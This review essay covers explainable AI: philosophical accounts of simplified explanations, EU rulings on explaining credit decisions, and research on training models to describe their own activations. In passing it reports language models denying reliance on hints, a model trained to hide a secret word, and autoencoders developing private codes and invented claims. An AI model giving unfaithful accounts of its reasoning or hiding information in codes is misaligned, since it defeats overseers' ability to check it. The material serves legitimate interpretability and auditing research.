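Fleisher concedes that anyone can invent a simple false model, so these benefits count only if the model also predicts well. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP, a related method based on game theory, often identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may be rare for now. But he rejects the claim that such methods fail in principle.

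The analogy is weakest when it comes to knowing where a simplification stops being accurate. Physicists know that the gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, and they can calculate the error elsewhere. The error in the loan example is also easy to calculate, since it equals the change in income multiplied by the change in years. A real black box has no such formula. Its developers can test how far from the original case the equation holds, but an applicant who sees only a bar chart of important features cannot tell.

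Some philosophers hold that the false part of an idealisation is merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true part. The loan equation is partly true, since each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.2 to this applicant's score. It misleads only if someone thinks the model itself calculates the score by addition, or applies the equation to a very different applicant. Much of the disagreement between Rudin and Fleisher is therefore about how readers will interpret the equation.

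### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell successful idealisations from deceptive ones. One of her examples of failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The distortion put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

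Her test begins with the purpose of the explanation. It then asks what kind of idealisation would suit that purpose, whether the method follows the rules for that kind, and whether users understand what they are getting. For methods like LIME she tries out a kind called minimalist idealisation, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Let *b* be the model and *e* the approximation. She considers three possible rules:

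- *map*: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*
- *elimination*: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of features and *Y* is any set that the approximation treats as irrelevant
- *prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*

The loan equation fails *map* because it approves the applicant with no income. *Map* is in effect Rudin's demand for perfect agreement, and as Sullivan points out, it ignores which features the approximation uses. *Elimination* addresses this one decision at a time. Take an applicant who earns £30,000 and started the job today. The model's score is 3 × 0 = 0, and the local equation gives income a weight of zero. This equation passes *elimination* because no change in income alone would get the applicant the loan. But telling the applicant that the lender ignores income would still be a mistake.

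Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests *elimination*. The sufficiency score, which tests the model on the highlighted words alone, comes close, but both elimination and the sufficiency score can leave the model with an unnatural input.

She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing. In one comparison, the best approximation method matched the black box's output in about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers have built models that hide their most important feature from both methods. A probable reason for an output may be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but someone whose application the model rejected wants the actual reason.

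An approximation can satisfy these rules and still mislead. The gas law works partly because the people who use it know where it is idealised, but loan applicants don't know where the explanation they receive has been simplified. A company can also choose whichever explanation its customers will find most agreeable. If an applicant's race lowered the score more than any other factor, advice to pay off a debt might be useful but still hide the main reason for the score. Sullivan would allow such advice as long as the lender makes clear that it is advice and not an account of the decision. This seems right, and it means that whether the advice is deceptive depends on how the lender presents it.

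### Fidelity to the model or to the world

An approximation can also be accurate without answering the reader's question. Suppose a medical model receives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but uses only the Fahrenheit figure. A method that varies each input separately will find that the Celsius figure has no effect on the model's output. A method that considers only combinations that can really occur will find the two figures equally informative, because both give the same temperature. The two kinds of method answer different questions, though researchers have argued over which is correct. Someone checking a model for discrimination needs the first kind, which shows what the model uses. Someone using a model to study a disease needs the second, which shows what is informative about patients.

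An explanation can be true of a system and still mislead its reader. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* discusses a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. "It predicted recovery because the patient has asthma" may be true of the system, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people would be wrong.

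Advice on how to get a different decision from a model has to be faithful to both the model and real life. Suppose a model scores loan applicants by multiplying their income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by their years in their current job. An applicant with two years in their job would have got the loan on an income of £35,000, because that gives a score of 3.5 × 2 = 7. But if they move to a new job that pays £40,000, their years in the current job fall to zero, and so does the score. Sullivan notes that most methods for generating such advice don't try to model how one feature affects another in real life.

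### Reasons like those people give

Zerilli thinks critics of simplified explanations demand more of machines than of people. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear that the council believes the ban is necessary to protect the local parks, not see scans of the councillors' brains. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is short and helps people predict what the council will do next. Zerilli argues that this is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, and that it should be enough when a machine does a human official's job. If a network "believes that snow indicates a wolf", we know enough to reject its classification. He claims only that treating the network as if it had beliefs makes its behaviour easier to predict, not that it literally has them.

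He acknowledges exceptions. Engineers repairing a fault need to know about the mechanism, and if nobody can account for a correlation, a reviewer may be unable to judge the decision even with a good explanation of the system.

Zerilli requires only that an explanation support predictions about as good as those that people's stated reasons allow, and significantly better than chance. This is a low bar, because false accounts can predict well. He accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the program used only age and criminal history, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would reflect a real correlation. It might tell a sociologist something, but a defendant who relied on it to contest the calculation would be objecting to a step the program didn't take.

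He also assumes that the systems he discusses, which are networks that classify things, are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take the reasons we attribute to them at face value. This assumption is much less safe for language models that write their own explanations, because they sometimes deny using a hint that changed their answer.

### Explanations that nobody understands

Zerilli and Fleisher both judge an explanation partly by what it does for its reader. The opposite view is that explanation is a relation between statements and facts that does not depend on the reader. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, discusses a defence of this view by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher. They argue that if a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from any longer set of laws that together imply that law. The longer version is harder to follow but no less an explanation. By this reasoning,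 a list of all a network's weights, together with the input, explains its output.

Páez replies that such a list contains no laws, only particular facts about one network. Hempel similarly objected to explaining a man's baldness by saying that he belongs to a school board whose members are all bald. Páez adds that nobody can verify the list, because many different settings of the weights would perform equally well. This second point seems mistaken, because anyone who has the file can read the weights, even if nobody can infer them from the network's behaviour.

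He proposes that we stop looking for a definition of explanation and ask whether people understand the system. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming knows the cause, but doesn't understand the warming without some grasp of how the greenhouse effect connects the two. Understanding in this sense is a skill that shows in what someone can do, such as work out what would happen if things were different, repair a system or even game it. A simplified model of a network then only has to be true enough for what its users need to do.

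De Regt also holds that standards of intelligibility change. Seventeenth-century scientists found forces intelligible only if they acted by contact, but after Newton's success, eighteenth-century scientists accepted action at a distance. If explanation depended on what people currently find intelligible, Newton's theory would not have explained the planets' motions until his readers found action at a distance intelligible.

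Räz avoids this result by requiring that people could grasp an explanation in principle, not that any particular person does. A difficult proof can therefore be an explanation even if only experts understand it. For other readers, he suggests a sketch, together with an expert who can say where it departs from the full explanation. This takes more work than sending everyone the same letter, but it addresses the problem that applicants don't know where an approximation stops working.

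A popular way to shorten an explanation is to address only the contrast the reader has in mind, as van Fraassen's account suggests. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that all explanations are contrastive. Räz disagrees, and warns that a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. For example, answering "What would I have to change to get the loan?" leaves out why the lender uses that model at all, which may be the better question.

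### Explanations that feel helpful

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised participants' confidence far more than their accuracy. Sullivan cites Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) as evidence that explanations can manipulate trust.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* reports a user study indicating that people may find an explanation drawn from the model's internals opaque or arbitrary. The explanations that people call useful and persuasive resemble the ones they give each other.

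Experiments that measure users' performance give mixed results, depending on the task and the kind of explanation. Páez describes one from 2021 in which counterfactuals ("with a lower value here, the advice would have been different") were no better than no explanation at helping people identify the factor that had decided the system's advice or predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped with the first task but not the second. He also cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study.

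*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system assisted people. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The explanations were of little use when people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and they contained little that people couldn't work out themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. Asking users which explanation they prefer might not reveal whether it improves their decisions.

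### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company turned down a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

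The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site. If the company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

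"Actually applied" rules out a plausible story that has nothing to do with the calculation, and "concise" and "intelligible" rule out a printout of the model. For the loan model in the example, one sentence about multiplying income by years would satisfy both requirements. For a large network, a company will have to simplify, and the ruling doesn't specify how accurate the simplification must be. But the customer must be able to challenge the decision, which limits how much the company can leave out. She couldn't challenge it using a letter that recommended paying off debts but omitted the main reason for her low score.

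Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a related right to people seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, and a postponement could also delay the article's practical effect.

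The article concerns the whole decision, not just the model's output. If a bank employee turned down an application after seeing a low score, the applicant would need an accurate account of both how the model calculated the score and how much the employee relied on it.

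## Training data drawn from a model's internals

A lender whose model turns down thousands of applicants can't have a researcher run experiments on every case. It takes less work to train a language model, the explainer, to write explanations of the lender's model, the target. Training requires examples of good explanations, called labels. The procedure chosen for producing labels in effect defines what counts as an explanation, because the explainer learns to write whatever that procedure would have written. An explainer trained on labels that people found convincing learns to write plausible explanations, while one trained on the results of experiments learns to predict those results.

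Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put this in a formula. For a target *M* and a question *q*, a procedure *T* produces the label *T*(*M*, *q*), and training minimises

loss = average over questions of −ln *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the explainer gives to the label. Suppose the label is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8. The label's probability is 0.4 and the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The target affects the loss only through the labels, so the explainer gains as much from reproducing a false label as from reproducing a true one.

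### Three kinds of label

Li and colleagues trained explainers on feature descriptions, activation-patching outcomes and input-ablation outcomes. A feature description is a phrase for the kind of input that activates a feature. The formal procedure for choosing one uses a simulator, which is a language model that reads a candidate description and a text, then predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The chosen description is the *E* that maximises

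average over texts of corr(*a*, *â*)

where *a* is the list of real activations along a text and *â* is the list that the simulator predicts from *E*. Here is an invented case:

| | flew | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |

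The description "city names" does best, but "capital cities" would do equally well on this sentence. Only a text that mentions a city that isn't a capital, such as New York, could show which description is more accurate.

Li and colleagues took the labels in their training data from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model had written each label after reading texts that activated the feature. Li and colleagues used the simulator mainly to score the explainers.

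The patching labels come from pairs of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Li and colleagues saved activations from the Rome sentence and inserted them at one word while the target model processed the Paris sentence. They labeled the output as changing to Italy if Italy became the model's top answer, and as remaining France otherwise.

The training data for input ablation comes from the hint setting, where a question includes a cue such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer model is given the question with the hint and has to predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

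When a question concerns an activation or a feature, the explainer receives it directly, in place of a word in its prompt.

### Scores and baselines

The explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues scored each description by its similarity to the label, as judged by another language model, and by its correlation on the simulator, multiplied by 100. They also asked the explainers to describe whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training.

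| Explainer | Similarity to label | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| The labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 | none |

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its label. An explainer that had only memorised its examples should score about the same, but the trained Llama did much better. The untrained Llama's scores are for the best of five attempts.

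Li and colleagues emphasise how little data this took. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final similarity score, or about 54 points, which is close to what the nearest-neighbour method achieved with all the data. It also reached 80% of its final simulator score on features and 89% on whole activations, but the untrained model had already reached 81% and 87%. The rise in similarity from 40 to 54 points is therefore better evidence that a small amount of training helped, although some of that rise may come from learning how Neuronpedia's labels are worded.

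Training made a far larger difference to predictions of experiments. Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, predicted the exact result of patching its own activations 5.0% of the time before training and 64.0% afterwards. Its accuracy on predictions about hints rose from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before training, it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half.

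### An explainer that beats its labels

The trained Llama explainer scored 45.1 on the simulator, and the human-readable labels it was meant to imitate scored 43.3. The explainer could outscore the labels because many of them are bad. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label describes technical terms for computational processes. The explainer described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. A person checked 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest similarity rating. About 27% of these low ratings were due to clear mistakes by the explainer, and about 43% were due to a wrong or vague label.

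Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* and offer an explanation for it. An explainer trained on thousands of noisy labels can improve on them, just as a line fitted through many noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the measurements. The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms an activation before the model processes it. They scored each description by having a model write texts to match it and measuring the share that activated the feature. One feature's training label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", was shared with 50 other features and scored 2%. With the adapter, the model wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100%.

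Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example for effect. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapter's descriptions scored 69.7% on average and the training labels 50.0%. Part of that difference arises because the adapter had six descriptions to choose from, while each label had only one wording. With five paraphrases added for each label, the labels scored 60.4%.

Averaging removes only errors that have no pattern. If the model that writes the labels always bases them on what activates a feature and never on the feature's effect on the output, the explainer will learn to do the same. The simulator is not a fully independent check on this, because Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels too. Heap and colleagues also found that descriptions of features in random networks can score as well as descriptions of features in trained ones, so an explainer could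 score well on such labels without describing anything its target had learned.

A low training loss is even weaker evidence. One small adapter trained by Pepper and colleagues multiplies the activation by a number and adds a fixed vector. The vector is the same for every feature, so it contains no information about any of them, yet it accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Without an activation, the vector makes the model produce generic descriptions in the style of the labels, so most of the improvement came from learning how labels usually sound.

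### The test for privileged access

Li and colleagues also ask whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. They train two models on the same explanations of one target model. One starts as a copy of the target and the other doesn't. If the copy does better on new questions, that counts as evidence of privileged access. Training changes the copy but not the target, so the two are no longer identical when the copy is tested.

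A copy might win simply because it is the better model, so the comparison needs to run in both directions. These are the percentages of exactly correct predictions:

| Target and task | Qwen3-8B explains | Llama-3.1-8B explains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patching | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hints | 56.7 | 63.8 |

In both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. This doesn't require a model to inspect its own computation. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can mostly rely on answering the question itself. Llama can't do this as well because it gets different questions wrong.

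The patching results have a similar weakness. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still better than Llama's score with the activation. Much of Qwen's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from reading the activation. Some of the answers may also have been easy to guess from the position of the patch, because in the training data with Llama as the target, patching the word for the new answer always changed the output.

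For feature descriptions, having similar activations mattered more than whether the explainer and target were the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with almost the same activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 on whole activations when the layer that converts the target's activations into its own format started with random weights. It scored 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained that layer to align the two models' activations. At least part of a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore comes from the format of the activations. Studies that test privileged access in other ways have reached conflicting results.

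### Questions about activations

An activation oracle is an explainer that takes activations and answers arbitrary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. When given the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn and asked for the secret word, the oracle often answered correctly. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, even though the activations in their training all came from the model before it learned its secret.

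The labels come from three sources, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Some questions are about instructions the target has received, such as to act like a pirate, and a model that can read the instructions writes the answers. Others are yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The third task is to reproduce the text just before or after the word whose activation the oracle receives. In every case the right answer is the one that agrees with some text, and none of the labels depend on what the target did with the information.

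An oracle can therefore get a perfect score by inferring something that the target has not inferred. In Anthropic's example, the target represents several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might draw that conclusion from the same facts. The description "The model thinks the user is Irish" would then be false, even though the oracle made a good inference about the user.

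In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace some of the oracles' faults to the questions about instructions. The answers often can't be recovered from the activation, so the oracle learns to guess or be vague. The oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

Their replacement data starts from the target's own chain of thought. Another model splits it in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. This brings the labels closer to a test of prediction, since the answer depends on what the target wrote next. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The oracles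 still frequently invent details. One remedy is to ask each question ten times and keep only answers given at least eight times. In the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases.

### Rebuilding the activation

Someone has to supply the answers for an activation oracle, which limits it to questions whose answers are already known. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by using a different criterion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. A text is good if *ĥ* is close to *h*:

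variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the texts explain 0.7 of the variance. The published autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also start from labels, first training the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

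The method has been useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Well before the reply began, the autoencoder's texts repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The researchers could also intervene on the model by editing the texts. When Opus was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house".

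The texts also contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean royal records, one text named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the autoencoders released for four open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their texts were unsupported or contradicted by the source. The check compares claims only with the source, so it could count a correct claim about the model's thinking as unsupported. A reader who had only these texts could still pick the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims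 became more common as reconstruction improved.

### False claims that cost nothing

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can pick out an activation without describing what it does. Suppose a text reads "active on words like 'sorry'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the reconstruction score. Intervening on the activation could distinguish these versions, because they imply different effects on the model's behavior.

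Editing the text in the couplet experiment did change what the model wrote, but the critics attribute this success to the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They argue that the score would have been just as high for a wrong description that led to the same activation, and I think they are right about the score. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an autoencoder from entirely implausible statements about what a model was thinking. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary autoencoders, although 99.3% of its output was implausible.

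Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the problem one claim at a time. The score is

*r* = (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

where *c* is the similarity between the real and rebuilt activations, and *f* is the average similarity when the two don't belong together. If *c* is 0.92 and *f* is 0.5, *r* is 0.84. Dingeto changed one specific claim in a text to a false alternative, such as a different name, and called the claim grounded if *r* fell by more than a threshold.

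For an autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B, the average *r* was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, because the reconstructor relied on the general meaning of the text. The 2.1% is a lower bound, since the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time in a check. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be under 8%. Many of the specific facts also seem to be absent from the activation, which would mean that the verbaliser made them up.

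In small networks trained on template stories, where the contents of every activation were known, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, as if two people had agreed that "he sells wool" would mean that he sells salt. The coded claims were false, but changing them ruined the reconstruction. A separately trained reconstructor depended much less on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and found little sign of any.

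Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims did not help. It learned to merge and repackage its sentences, and the share of grounded claims stayed the same. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target instead:

loss = (loss on predicting text) + *w* × (loss on reading chosen facts from the activation)

Simple linear predictors read the chosen facts, and *w* sets how much those facts matter. Because the facts come from outside the model, a separate predictor can later check what a text claims about them. In the template stories, new verbalisers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the verbaliser's claims that a word was in the passage were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate predictor was far more reliable than the verbaliser. When Dingeto had an adversary insert false claims chosen to keep the reconstruction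 score high, the predictor still ranked a true claim above a false one about 95% of the time, but it did no better than chance without RECAP.

The remedy covers only the facts someone chose in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires further training. It also shows what the activation stores, but not whether the model uses it. Patching the stored facts in Pythia hardly affected its behaviour, so a text could pass every check and still have nothing to do with why the model gave its answer.

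Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor instead. The usual one outputs a single activation, so a useful text may not improve its reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a text correctly narrows it to left or right. The best single guess is the average of the possibilities, which is zero with or without the text. Their reconstructor learns the whole range of activations that fit a text, so the text is rewarded for ruling out up and down. This reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for one model and by about 10 percentage points for the other two. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues note that the new criterion doesn't guarantee truth either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) conjectures that this is a general limit, because an objective based only on reconstruction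 rewards text for distinguishing one activation from another, whether or not the text is true.

### What the labels establish

The labels differ in the kind of claim they can support:

| Source of labels | What makes a label right | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | It predicts where the feature is active | Correlational |
| Activation patching | It gives the output after the patch | Causal |
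| Input ablation | It gives the answer without the hint | Causal |
| Activation oracles | It agrees with instructions, a dataset or nearby text | Correlational |
| Autoencoders | The activation can be rebuilt from it | Correlational |

Even an explainer that predicts its labels perfectly has the same limits as those labels. One trained on feature descriptions may name something that only accompanies the real trigger, such as "capital cities" for a feature that responds to all cities. An oracle may report what is in the text instead of how the target model processed it. In both cases, the explainer's fluent answer doesn't reveal the error, and someone would have to run an intervention to find it.

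Causal labels have problems too. In the patching experiments, Li and colleagues averaged activations over a block of eight or nine layers and inserted that average into every layer of the block. An ordinary input would probably never put the model in that state. The labels correctly report what happened, but an explainer trained on them may be learning how the target model behaves when someone disrupts it. Grant and colleagues raised this concern about patching in general.

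Removing a hint avoids this, because a question without a hint is an ordinary prompt. But those labels cover only one kind of cue in one kind of question, so training on them doesn't teach an explainer about misleading parameter names. Extending them means making many more kinds of edits to prompts and recording what the target does. Tools that read activations have so far helped people little in predicting a model's behaviour under such edits.

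## Training data drawn from counterfactual experiments

Researchers can find out how an edit to a prompt affects a model without access to the model's internals. They change the prompt, run the model again, compare the two sets of responses, and use the result as the label. The hard part is choosing the edit. Most edits have no interesting effect, and others, such as swapping one country for another in a question about capital cities, have effects that need no explanation. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by planting a hint in the prompt, which limits the labels to influences they already had in mind.

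Karvonen and colleagues wanted labels for influences that nobody had planted. They produce these labels with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which includes the automated search that found the randomNum error.

### How CHIVE produces a label

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts.
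2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are. If something unexpected happens in at least 30% of them, the investigator writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. Investigate. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit the target writes a new batch of responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every one.
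4. Verify. A judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation. Investigations with low scores drop out.

For `randomNum`, the question is whether the response gives the range as `min` to about `max`. Its wording is the same for every edit, so the error rates are comparable.

Each experiment then becomes a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard anything in between. The randomNum experiments come out like this:

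| Edit | Error rate | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a`, `b` | 87% to 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them `range`, `offset` | 87% to 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask for bugs | 87% to 43% | 43 | None |
| Rename them `upper`, `lower` | 87% to 57% | 30 | None |
| Add a comment on what they do | 87% to 73% | 13 | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 87% to 93% | 7 | False |

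The gap between 15 and 50 allows for random variation. With 30 responses per prompt, a measured change can easily be off by 10 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would give some edits the wrong label. The gap also excludes most rarer behaviours from the data. If a behaviour occurs in 30% of responses, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 30 points.

The label rule does not cover the request for bugs, and the investigator's written report on randomNum understated the effect of that request. A language model writes these reports and can get causes wrong, so every score in the study is based on measured outcomes rather than on the reports.

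A correctly labelled claim can still make a poor test question, so Karvonen and colleagues use language models as judges to filter the claims. They drop a claim if the supposed cause is too vague, for instance if some mixture of story elements tends to produce a certain character name, or if the edit changed several things at once, making it unclear which one mattered. They also have an agent redo the edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and drop the claim if the effect doesn't recur. Together with a step that balances true and false claims, this reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The filters favour behaviour with a clear cause, so the scores below probably overstate everyone's ability to predict a model. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the main tests without the filters and reached the same conclusions.

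They also ran the pipeline on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. One user had asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A hint test would have missed this, because nobody would have thought of the list's order as a hint.

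### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that make activations readable: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor model read a conversation with Gemma and a claim about it, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

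| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, with larger and smaller query limits, and after an overnight search for better prompts.

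The predictors did use the tools. Karvonen and colleagues report that for randomNum, the natural language autoencoder produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the same predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

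The outputs almost never connected cause to effect. They usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see those in the conversation. For 479 true claims, another model searched the autoencoder's texts for a statement that one thing caused the other, and found such a statement for three of them. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001. This isn't very surprising, since training these tools never involves testing whether one thing causes another.

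The same tools have done well at uncovering secrets that researchers trained into a model, such as the hidden word in the Taboo game. A concept that is active in the network but absent from the conversation is a strong clue to a secret. When a model behaves oddly without being deliberately trained to, the cause is usually a phrase in the prompt that doesn't stand out.

The tools might still help suggest hypotheses, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that people often need them for this. They took four published case studies in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, including the one about replies in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the case studies, and asked for five possible causes. In every case the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

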